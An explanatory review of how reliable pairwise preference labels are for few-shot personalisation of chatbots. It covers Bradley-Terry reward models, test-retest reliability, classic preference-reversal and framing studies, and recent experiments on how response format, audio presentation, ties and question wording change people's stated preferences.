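# Reliability of preference elicitation and few-shot personalisation from pairwise comparisons

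## Pairwise preferences, reward models and what reliability means

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Developers of AI systems use it to fit a model's answers to human taste, sometimes that of a single person. For example, a new chatbot user might see two answers to the same question, one brisk and one chatty, and click the one they prefer. After ten such choices, the assistant starts to write in the style the clicks suggest. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a system that works roughly this way, with ten to twenty questions per user.

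How useful those ten choices are depends on whether the person would choose the same way on another day, or in answer to a slightly different question. It also depends on whether the assistant would turn out the same if their choices changed.

### From one click to a reward model

A pairwise comparison shows a person two options and asks which one they prefer. The recorded answer, called a preference label, contains only the prompt, the two responses, and which of them won. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert shows scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better", but adds that almost everyone reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected before training. The data then no longer distinguishes a strong preference from near indifference. Developers use preference labels when nobody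 can mark an answer right or wrong, as in Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

A reward model learns from the labels to score responses. It is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until the responses people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. Developers can then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or they can leave the chatbot unchanged, generate several responses to each prompt, and send the user the highest-scoring one.

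Ordinary reward models pool everyone's labels. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, they usually need thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, far more than a single user will provide. Pooling works well enough while people broadly agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a case where it fails. One user prefers a formal response, another prefers a casual one, and the pooled model gives the two responses nearly equal scores, which suits neither user. Training would also produce nearly equal scores if both people had no preference and clicked at random. To tell these situations apart, someone has to question the same person more than once.

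A per-user reward model avoids the averaging, because its scores depend on who the user is, but it needs labels from each user. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that every label requires the user to inspect and compare two responses, so a new user contributes only a handful. Few-shot personalisation means fitting a model from that handful, typically five to twenty labels. A common approach is to learn from other people which features of a response matter, and to use the new user's labels only to set the user weights, which are numbers for how much each feature counts for that user. Even so, ten two-way choices have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and each label is a tenth of all the evidence about the user, so one careless click might matter, whereas it would hardly matter among 100,000 labels.

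### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of these systems, pooled or personal, share one assumption about how scores relate to choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, sets the probability that a person chooses A over B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0 for some user. The difference is 1.1 and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that this user picks A three times out of four. A difference of zero would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%.

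The preference a reward model predicts between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the responses to one prompt score 101 and 100 and the responses to another score 1 and 0, and both pairs imply the same 73% preference for the higher-scoring response. A score of 100 means nothing by itself, so anyone checking whether two fitted models agree has to compare their score differences or their predictions.

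Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Each label adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. Suppose the user from the example sees the same pair four times and picks A three times. A score difference of 0 gives a total penalty of 2.77. A difference of 3, which makes A nearly certain, gives 3.19 because the one choice of B adds a large penalty. The best fit is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which gives a total penalty of 2.25 and reproduces the three-to-one split.

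Random variation, such as the stray choice of B, is not evidence against the model. That choice is the only sign in these labels that the preference is weak. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes observed preferences as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths, and on that view a person with a weak preference will sometimes choose the other option.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) instead defines the label as the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so a user whose reward for A is higher always picks A. Under that definition, a single reversal means that the rewards changed or that the record is wrong, whereas under Bradley-Terry it can also happen by chance.

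Variation with a pattern does count against the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the formula's assumptions, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No three scores can reproduce the choices of a user who favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each three times in four. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting then leads to the closest match within the Bradley-Terry family. If the three pairs come up equally often, the closest match here gives all three options equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a user with no preference among them.

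The position of the responses on the screen can also mislead. Two users might each pick A three times in four, one because of a weak preference for A wherever it appears, and the other by always picking A when it is on the left and picking at random when it is on the right. If both positions are equally common, both users end up with the same score difference of 1.1, and only a record of the positions would show that the second user is partly responding to the layout. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that choosing A in 75% of contexts can be a "quantifiable weak preference" and that training on it is defensible, even where people construct the preference while answering. It objects that Bradley-Terry-type models do not separate such a preference from variation with wording or presentation order, or from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no opinion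 on the question.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its designers intended. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) applies this distinction to labelling, where the usual quality check is whether different people agree. That check is of little use for personalisation, because the reason to personalise is that users disagree. The relevant property is test-retest reliability, the consistency of one person's answers over time.

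*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) limits the definition of reliability to cases where the thing being measured has not changed. Its example is a person's height. Readings that vary by several inches from one day to the next point to a measurement error, perhaps because the person wore shoes for some of them. A gradual loss of height over decades is real, because most people get shorter as they age. Preference labels are ambiguous in the same way. A chatbot user who chose long explanations in January and short ones in June may be an unreliable respondent, or may have learned the subject in between.

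Reliability can be perfect while validity is poor. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative". If that person were asked on each of the ten screens which answer is more helpful, they would pick the more informative one all ten times, and would do so again next month. But suppose they need answers short enough to act on between meetings. Their labels would record informativeness perfectly and the fitted model would predict further labels very well, yet the assistant would become steadily more exhausting to use.

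Asking again will not expose the problem, because the user repeats the misreading. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) makes a similar point about panels of raters, whose consistency with one another does not show that their ratings capture the intended quality. Consistency is still necessary, because a user's answers can't closely track the intended quality if they are mostly random.

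### What can be stable, and how to measure it

When an assistant is personalised from pairwise comparisons, four things can be stable or unstable: a single answer, a person's answers across formats, the fitted user weights, and the response the fitted model would select. Stability in one does not guarantee stability in the others.

The simplest measure of a single answer's reliability is repeat agreement, the share of comparisons on which the same person picks the same option on two occasions. If the two answers are independent, a user who picks A 75% of the time gives matching answers with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. So even a person whom the Bradley-Terry model describes perfectly will reverse three answers in eight on comparisons like this one. A user who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it for that reason alone, which raises repeat agreement without making the preference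 any stronger.

With more than two repetitions, researchers can use the modal share, which is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match their most frequent answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) use this measure in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* and call it "response stability". Someone who picks the same option 8 times out of 10 has a modal share of 80%. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, but a person who answers by tossing a fair coin averages about 62% over ten repetitions. Over only two repetitions they average 75%, because the two answers match by chance half the time. A modal share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of repetitions.

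Neither measure can detect a change caused by the elicitation format, the form in which a person gives an answer, such as a choice, a ranking or a numerical rating. The user who clicks A over B might give B the higher mark when asked to rate each response out of ten. That user could repeat both answers consistently for months, so finding the contradiction requires asking the same person to judge the same two responses in both formats.

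The user weights can change even when most of the answers stay the same, because a few comparisons rarely determine a single set of weights. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the weights as uncertain in *The Missing Coefficients* and track which trade-offs remain plausible after the user's choices. Their system merges several specialised models, using the average of the plausible weights as the proportions, so a shift in that average directly changes the assistant.

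If the system instead selects among ready-made responses, a shift in the weights may or may not change which response the user gets. Suppose a model scores responses by brevity and warmth. This user's labels from March give weights of 1.0 for brevity and 0.8 for warmth, and the labels from April give 0.8 and 1.0.

| Response | Brevity | Warmth | Score with March weights | Score with April weights |
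| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.54 | 1.52 |

When the chatbot generates all three responses, the system sends Z in both months, so the change in weights doesn't affect what the user receives. If the chatbot generates only X and Y, the user gets X in March and Y in April.

Model agreement is the share of new comparisons on which two models fitted to the same person at different times predict the same choice. Boerstler and colleagues, who asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pairing of patients. In their simpler design, each patient had four features with three possible values each, which gives 81 possible patients and 81 × 81 = 6,561 pairings. Model agreement counts only which option each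 model predicts, so doubling all of a person's weights leaves it at 100%, even though the predicted probabilities move further from 50%.

Model agreement also depends on which new comparisons are chosen, since two quite different models will agree on pairs where one option is better in every respect. High agreement is also easy to achieve if it is the only goal, because a system that ignored the ten clicks and gave every user the same pooled reward model would reach 100%.

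## How the response format changes the stated preference

The classic example of people contradicting themselves between two formats comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs, such as this one:

| Bet | Outcomes | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
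| Safe | 99% chance of winning $4, 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% chance of winning $16, 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing the bets and chose one from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the risky bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

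Careless answering is a poor explanation, because the contradictions were almost entirely in one direction. In 42.5% of cases a student chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher, and in 3.1% a student chose the risky bet but priced the safe one higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have one true preference per pair and sometimes misreport it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If p is the share of cases in which the true preference is for the safe bet, the observed frequencies require p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25.

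The students did not seem indifferent either. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 for choices they later contradicted and 3.06 for choices they stuck to.

In a later experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money and gave every answer three times. The usual contradiction, choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher, still appeared in 32% of cases, and the opposite one in 5%. One student chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the risky one at 500, then 650, then 550. His choices agreed perfectly across the repeats, but his prices ranked the bets in the opposite order every time.

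Someone could exploit this by selling him the risky bet for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he prefers, and then buying the safe bet from him for 400. He would have lost 150 points and gained nothing. Two of the 11 participants whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed refused to change any answer, even after hearing about trades like this.

Economists had reason to doubt the result, because their theory of choice assumes that the same underlying values determine both answers. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the effect survived the changes of method they tried (Collins and James, 2015). In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas, where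 it extended to bets that lose money on average.

In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether studied how repetition, feedback and market settings affect preference reversals. According to Collins and James, these conditions made reversals rarer, although reversals still occurred in the first round of an auction. A chatbot user who clicks on a response gets no comparable feedback on that choice.

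### Why choosing and pricing differ

The psychologists think people weigh a bet's features differently when choosing than when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this with 49 pairs of bets in which the prizes and losses varied. The difference between the two possible losses correlated at 0.82 with the number of people who chose the safe bet, but had no such correlation with prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with the number who priced the risky bet higher, and hardly at all (−0.03) with choices.

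*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes reversals mainly to people overpricing bets that offer a small chance of a large prize. It explains this overpricing by scale compatibility. Prizes and prices are both amounts of money, so people give the prize more weight when they state a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier suggested that a person pricing the risky bet might start from its $16 prize and adjust downwards for the poor odds, but not far enough. The price of the safe bet would start at $4 and need almost no adjustment.

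If something similar happens with chatbot responses, a reward model fitted to someone's clicks would learn different user weights from one fitted to their star ratings. Collecting more answers in both formats would make each set of weights more precise for its own format, but would not make the two sets agree.

### Side by side or one at a time

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose between bets shown in pairs but priced bets shown one at a time, so the tasks differed in both the kind of answer and the number of bets shown. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated the second difference by always asking for an amount of money and changing only whether people saw one option or both.

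In one of his studies, students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. Some saw both candidates and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries they offered:

| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Salary when students saw both | Salary when students saw one |
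| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a 4.9 average meant at their own university, but few could tell whether 70 KY programs was a lot. On a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"), their ratings averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. Seeing 70 next to 10 made the difference obvious, so they gave experience more weight.

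Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the same pattern in judgements of how to settle a dispute between neighbours. When participants saw both options together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. An equal split is easy to recognise as fair, but it is harder to judge whether $600 is a good settlement without another figure to compare it with.

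The completeness of a chatbot's answer is probably hard to judge without a second answer to compare it with. Suppose one answer about a medicine lists four side effects and another lists nine. Someone who reads only the shorter list may not notice anything is missing, though they can tell immediately whether the tone is friendly. A pairwise comparison would then give completeness more weight than the user gives it in ordinary use, when they see a single answer.

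The comparison may still be right, since the user may well want the other five side effects once they know about them. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) points out that the experiments do not show whether either way of judging is reliable. A developer has to decide whether the assistant should match what users notice when they read one answer, or what they would care about if they saw the alternative.

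### Ratings and rankings of chatbot responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for the same kind of contradiction in feedback on AI responses. They recruited 26 crowd workers to judge responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Half saw one response at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. The other half saw two responses and either picked the better one or answered "equal", a task the researchers called ranking. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three.

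To compare the formats, they converted each pair of ratings into a ranking. The response with the higher rating won, and two equal ratings counted as "equal". The formats agreed on a pair only if both gave the same result. The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks in place of the workers, the disagreement rate was 58% on about 42,000 pairs.

Most of this disagreement involved ties. The two formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of the pairs that people judged. On another 45%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. Many ties are expected because about 80% of responses scored above 4 on the seven-point scale. If ratings were spread evenly and independently over 5, 6 and 7, a third of pairs would tie by chance. A worker who slightly preferred one of two good responses might also have given both a 6.

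Different people did the rating and the ranking, so some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's ranking with the combined ranking of three others, counting half a match when only one side answered "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and rankings is 63.1%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second combines three people's answers on both sides, which should raise agreement. Still, it is hard to attribute most of the 59.4% disagreement to the format.

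*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) removed differences in taste between annotators by having the same people score responses and compare them in pairs. The 720 examples came from a dataset published by Anthropic, each with two responses to the same conversation. Thirty-three annotators on a graduate course scored single responses from 1 to 5. At a different time, and in a different order, they compared the same responses in pairs and could state no preference.

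| Result for each pair | Bansal and colleagues (different people) | Dsouza and Kovatchev (same people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% | 60% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 12% |

When the same person answered in each format, the results differed on 40% of pairs. This is an upper estimate of the format's effect, because annotators would also have changed some answers if they had repeated the task in the same format, and the study did not measure how many. The firmest conclusion is that outright contradictions were much less common than the headline figures suggest, at about one pair in eight.

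Bansal and colleagues also had people see both responses together but rate each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the ratings of responses shown alone on 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same, so seeing the responses together may have changed the ratings, as it did in Hsee's experiments. However, the single ratings were not repeated, so the 58% again includes ordinary inconsistency.

### How the format affects which model wins

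The format can matter again when developers test the finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected responses with those of an OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When people judged by ranking, unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time. Responses selected by the model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the model trained on rankings won 45.1%. When people judged by rating instead, selection raised the win rate by 5 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 points with the rankings-trained one.

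Each model did better when evaluated in the format it was trained on, which the researchers call evaluation inconsistency. The 5.9-point gap in favour of the rankings-trained model is substantial, but the 0.7-point gap the other way is too small to mean much with 553 instructions, where the standard error of a single win rate can be about 2 points. The experiment still shows that a clear advantage under one format can vanish under another. A developer who personalises an assistant from clicks and then tests it with more clicks could miss this.

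### The same words as text and as audio

Elicitation formats can also differ in whether people read or hear the options. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts with two chatbot responses each and used a speech program to turn the responses into audio. One group read the responses and another listened to them. Both groups rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100 that did not display the number, then chose one of the two responses or a tie.

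The researchers averaged about nine people's ratings for each response and checked which response had the higher average. Readers and listeners favoured the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a larger gap between the ratings.

Audio may not have caused all 47 mismatches, because two groups of readers would also disagree about some close pairs. A statistical model of the individual ratings gives better evidence. On average, audio did not favour either response, but the model fitted significantly better when the effect of audio could differ between prompts. The effect had a standard deviation of about 13 points on the slider across prompts. Audio therefore seems to have moved preferences in different directions on different prompts, so no single correction could turn text labels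 into audio labels.

Broukhim and colleagues offer possible reasons why readers and listeners preferred different responses. Both groups rated longer responses higher, but the effect was weaker among listeners, who could not skim or see how much text there was. Listeners who explained their choices mentioned "user" and "help" more often, while readers mentioned "detail". The two groups also preferred different responses on 68% of prompts that made sense only with the preceding conversation, compared with 35% of prompts that stood on their own.

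The result may not hold for natural speech, because all the responses came from systems that wrote text to be read, and a synthetic voice read them aloud. It does apply to a voice assistant that bases its user weights on choices the person made on a screen.

### Forced choices, ties and graded scales

Developers also decide whether people may decline to choose. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparisons, people had no preference 20% of the time. At that rate, if an interface forces a user to choose on ten pairs, about two labels will be arbitrary, and the fitted model will treat them just like the other eight.

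A "no preference" button lets users mark pairs in which they find both options equally good, but developers often discard these answers. Bansal and colleagues removed every "equal" pair before training on rankings, because the standard method requires a winner and a loser. Nearly half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings were ties. If a single user labels ten pairs and two are ties, dropping them leaves eight labels, and the model doesn't learn that the user found the two options in each dropped pair equally good.

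A tie is evidence that two scores should be close, and the Bradley-Terry model can use it. One way is to count the tie as half a win for each response. If d is the difference between the scores, the penalty becomes

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d).

When a tie is counted as half a win for each option, the logistic loss depends on d, the difference between their scores. The loss is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 0.84 at d = 1.1. Fitting the model to a tie therefore pulls the two scores together, so the tie is used instead of being discarded.

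Ties are hard to interpret because people differ in how large a difference they need before they name a winner. In the audio experiment, when people declared a winner, the median gap between their two ratings was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. The same slight preference might therefore become a win in one format and a tie in the other. A tie could also mean that the person liked both responses, disliked both, or couldn't judge them.

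Graded scales record how strong a preference is, but raters use them differently. The crowd workers in Bansal and colleagues' study often gave the top score of 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so less than 5% of the time. If a user gives nearly everything a 7, their ratings reveal little about which responses they prefer, even if they would readily choose between two of them.

A fine rating scale can help researchers correct small biases. In the audio experiment, people rated whichever response came second about 2.6 points higher. Researchers can estimate that advantage from slider ratings and subtract it. In a forced choice between two nearly equal responses, this bias could decide the winner, and researchers could not detect it from that one label. Broukhim and colleagues therefore recommend continuous ratings for audio.

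The strength of a preference is only a partial guide to which labels to trust. For chatbot responses, readers and listeners agreed more often when the gap was large, and in Bansal and colleagues' data the rating gaps were widest on pairs where both formats picked the same winner. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, however, felt just as strongly about the choices they went on to contradict. In each pair of bets, one had the better odds and the other the bigger prize, and changing the format shifted the weight the students gave to each. A strong preference may therefore survive random error but still reverse when the format changes what people attend to.

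### Are pairwise choices more reliable than ratings?

Many developers prefer pairwise comparisons because they expect them, with good reason, to be more reliable than ratings. A person who compares two poems doesn't have to decide what a 5 out of 7 means, or remember how strict they were an hour ago. Bansal and colleagues note that rankings are easy to collect even for requests where a rating is hard to assign, such as a poem in Shakespearean style. Their rankings also produced fewer ties than their ratings, 31% against 41%. Hsee's experiments show that putting options side by side helps people judge features that mean little in isolation.

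Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the claim by checking how often two annotators agreed in each format. Annotators agreed exactly on 59% of pairs when they compared responses directly, against 54% when the researchers derived preferences from single scores. But they also picked opposite winners more often in direct comparisons, on 19% of pairs against 14%. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises larger disagreements more, was almost the same for the two formats, at 0.40 and 0.38. When the researchers included the strength of the preference, agreement was slightly higher for single scores, at 0.48 against 0.43.

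The study found no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous. The examples that caused serious disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that caused it in the other, so switching to comparisons replaced some difficult cases with new ones. This single study of 33 students measured agreement between people, not test-retest reliability, and a format could do well on one and badly on the other.

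Consistency alone does not settle which response format to use. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, prices were far more uniform than choices. 70% of the students never priced a safe bet above the risky bet from the same pair, while most of them chose the safe bet in some pairs and the risky one in others. Yet Tversky and colleagues consider the prices to be the distorted responses, because they depended mostly on the size of the prize.

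## How question wording and presentation change the stated preference

A change of wording can reverse people's choices even when the response format stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine an outbreak that experts expect to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read about lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read about deaths:

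| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% |

Both versions used the same outbreak size, possible outcomes, probabilities and closing question ("Which of the two programs would you favor?"). If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the certain option is the same in both rows, and so is the gamble. The rows differ only in how they describe the options, which psychologists call framing.

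Each student saw only one version, so no student's own answers could show a reversal. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently with the other wording, because 72% chose the certain option with the first wording and only 22% with the second. In a Bradley-Terry model, the certain option scores 0.94 higher than the gamble with the first wording and 1.27 lower with the second. A reward model trained on an equal mix of the two, with no record of the wording, would give the two programmes nearly equal scores, because 47% of the labels favour the certain option.

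Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble. The instructions called the estimates exact, which should discourage readers from taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, even though the phrase doesn't mention the other 400.

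### Three ways to judge the same route

The disease problem can't show which wording came closer to the students' real values, because nobody had an independent record of those values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by teaching people what to value before asking for their preferences.

Participants in the study learned to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, or 2 on brick roads, and a coin added 1. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the trip. After practising, participants compared pairs of short routes, usually three moves long. Since everyone had learned the same scoring rule, the researchers could attribute differences between groups mainly to how they asked for preferences.

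Even with a known scoring rule, there is more than one sensible way to compare two unfinished trips. A preference model is an assumption about how people turn rewards into choices, and the researchers considered three:

- **Reward collected** (the technical term is partial return) counts only the points earned on the route shown.
- **Regret** measures how many points the driver's decisions gave up compared with the best possible decisions.
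- **Change in expected outcome** adds the points earned to the best total the driver can expect from the end of the route, then subtracts the best total they could expect at the start.

The paper illustrates the difference with a coin and a goal. With simple numbers, suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. On one route, it spends three moves fetching a coin and ends six moves from the goal. On the other, it drives straight towards the goal for three moves and ends two moves away. It passes no more coins after either route.

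| | Coin route | Direct route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward collected | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best total still available | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final total | 42 | 45 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Two people who know the scoring rule and want the same thing from the trip can still favour different routes. Someone who judges by reward collected should favour the coin route by 1 point, while someone who judges by regret should favour the direct route by 3 points. Under the logistic formula, the first person has a 73% chance of choosing the coin route and the second has a 95% chance of choosing the direct route.

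In this example, change in expected outcome gives the same answer as regret because nothing is left to chance. The two measures differ when luck matters. Suppose a driver who can expect 40 points enters a tunnel, without losing any points for doing so, and comes out with equal probability at a place worth 46 points or one worth 34. If entering was the best decision available, regret is zero either way, but the change in expected outcome is +6 if the driver is lucky and −6 if not.

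### Showing a number or teaching a rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first tried displaying numbers beside the routes. One group saw the reward collected on each route, another saw the regret, and a control group saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers. All three groups, of about 40 people each, answered the question "Which shows better behavior?"

Showing people either the reward collected on each route or its regret had a large effect on their answers. A rule that always picks the route with more reward collected matched 48.6% of the control group's answers, but 75.3% of the answers from people who could see that number. For regret, the match rose from 55.9% to 75.8%. Developers could not normally show these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function they are trying to learn from the preference labels.

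In the second experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing routes by it, with feedback. They then labelled 50 pairs each without seeing the numbers. Their answers moved significantly towards the rule they had learned. The effect can't be credited to training alone, because the question also changed. One group saw "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"

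Learning the rule did not necessarily make participants believe it. When asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring route was better, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people trained to go by reward collected averaged 4.2, while those trained on regret averaged 6.3. The first group's labels therefore reflect the rule they learned better than they reflect what they thought.

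Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also taught participants the rule on the delivery task and then asked for their preferences about a spaceship game with different scoring. The training still worked for reward collected but had no detectable effect for regret. Participants in the regret group found it harder to stay focused, and the researchers suspect that learning a demanding calculation and then a new game tired them out.

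### Changing only the question

The third experiment is closest to what a chatbot developer could do. Nine people per group received the same training in the game and saw the same set of route pairs, but with different questions:

- The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"
- The group steered towards reward collected saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- The group steered towards regret saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

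The "immediate outcomes" wording shifted the answers: collected reward predicted 65.2% of answers under this wording, compared with 54.8% in the control group (p = 0.016). The "decision-making" wording had no significant effect. Regret predicted 68.7% of answers under that wording and 69.9% in the control group (p = 0.71). A second test, which compared the probabilities each preference model gave to the answers, led to the same conclusions.

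One reason may be that people already judged routes by something like regret, which left the "decision-making" wording less to change. With the neutral question, regret predicted about 70% of their choices, while the reward collected predicted only about 55%.

The next experiment added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, with ten people per group. The control and "decision-making" questions stayed the same. A third group saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as the points earned. Neither the "decision-making" nor the "start with" wording significantly moved answers towards its target, but the "start with" wording unintentionally moved them significantly towards regret.

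The table combines the results of the experiments. Each percentage is the share of answers that picked the better route on the target measure.

| What the researchers changed | Target | Control group | Changed group | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the number | Reward collected | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Reward collected | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
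| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Reward collected | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Question | Reward collected | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected outcome | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

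The wording results rest on few people. Each person supplied about 50 labels, but the statistical tests treat every label as independent, so one or two participants with unusual habits could affect the results more than the p-values reflect. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the first wording experiment for failing a comprehension test or preferring a route that ended in a sheep, so the results describe people who understood the game well. With nine or ten people per group, a null result does not show that a wording has no effect.

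In the experiments that displayed numbers or trained people on the delivery task, each preference model best fitted the answers of the group steered towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that if the changes had only helped people understand the scoring rule, a group's answers would have become easier to predict under both models.

The researchers also fitted reward functions to the labels and checked how well a vehicle would drive if it maximised them. In the game without tunnels, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did when the fitting method assumed the matching preference model. The researchers judged this from performance curves and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The improvement from the "decision-making" wording is odd because that wording barely changed how well regret predicted the labels,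 so this result needs repeating with more people.

Choosing between two chatbot responses is usually a single-step decision, and according to the paper, the three preference models largely coincide for such decisions. They could differ again in longer conversations. For example, a student might say, without being confused, that a tutor's full solution has the better immediate outcome but that a hint is the better teaching decision.

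### Distorted answers and different questions

In the disease problem, nothing about the programmes justifies switching from one to the other when the wording changes. In the delivery game, however, the coin route has the better immediate outcome and the direct route reflects better decisions, so a person who switches routes when the wording changes has answered two different questions correctly.

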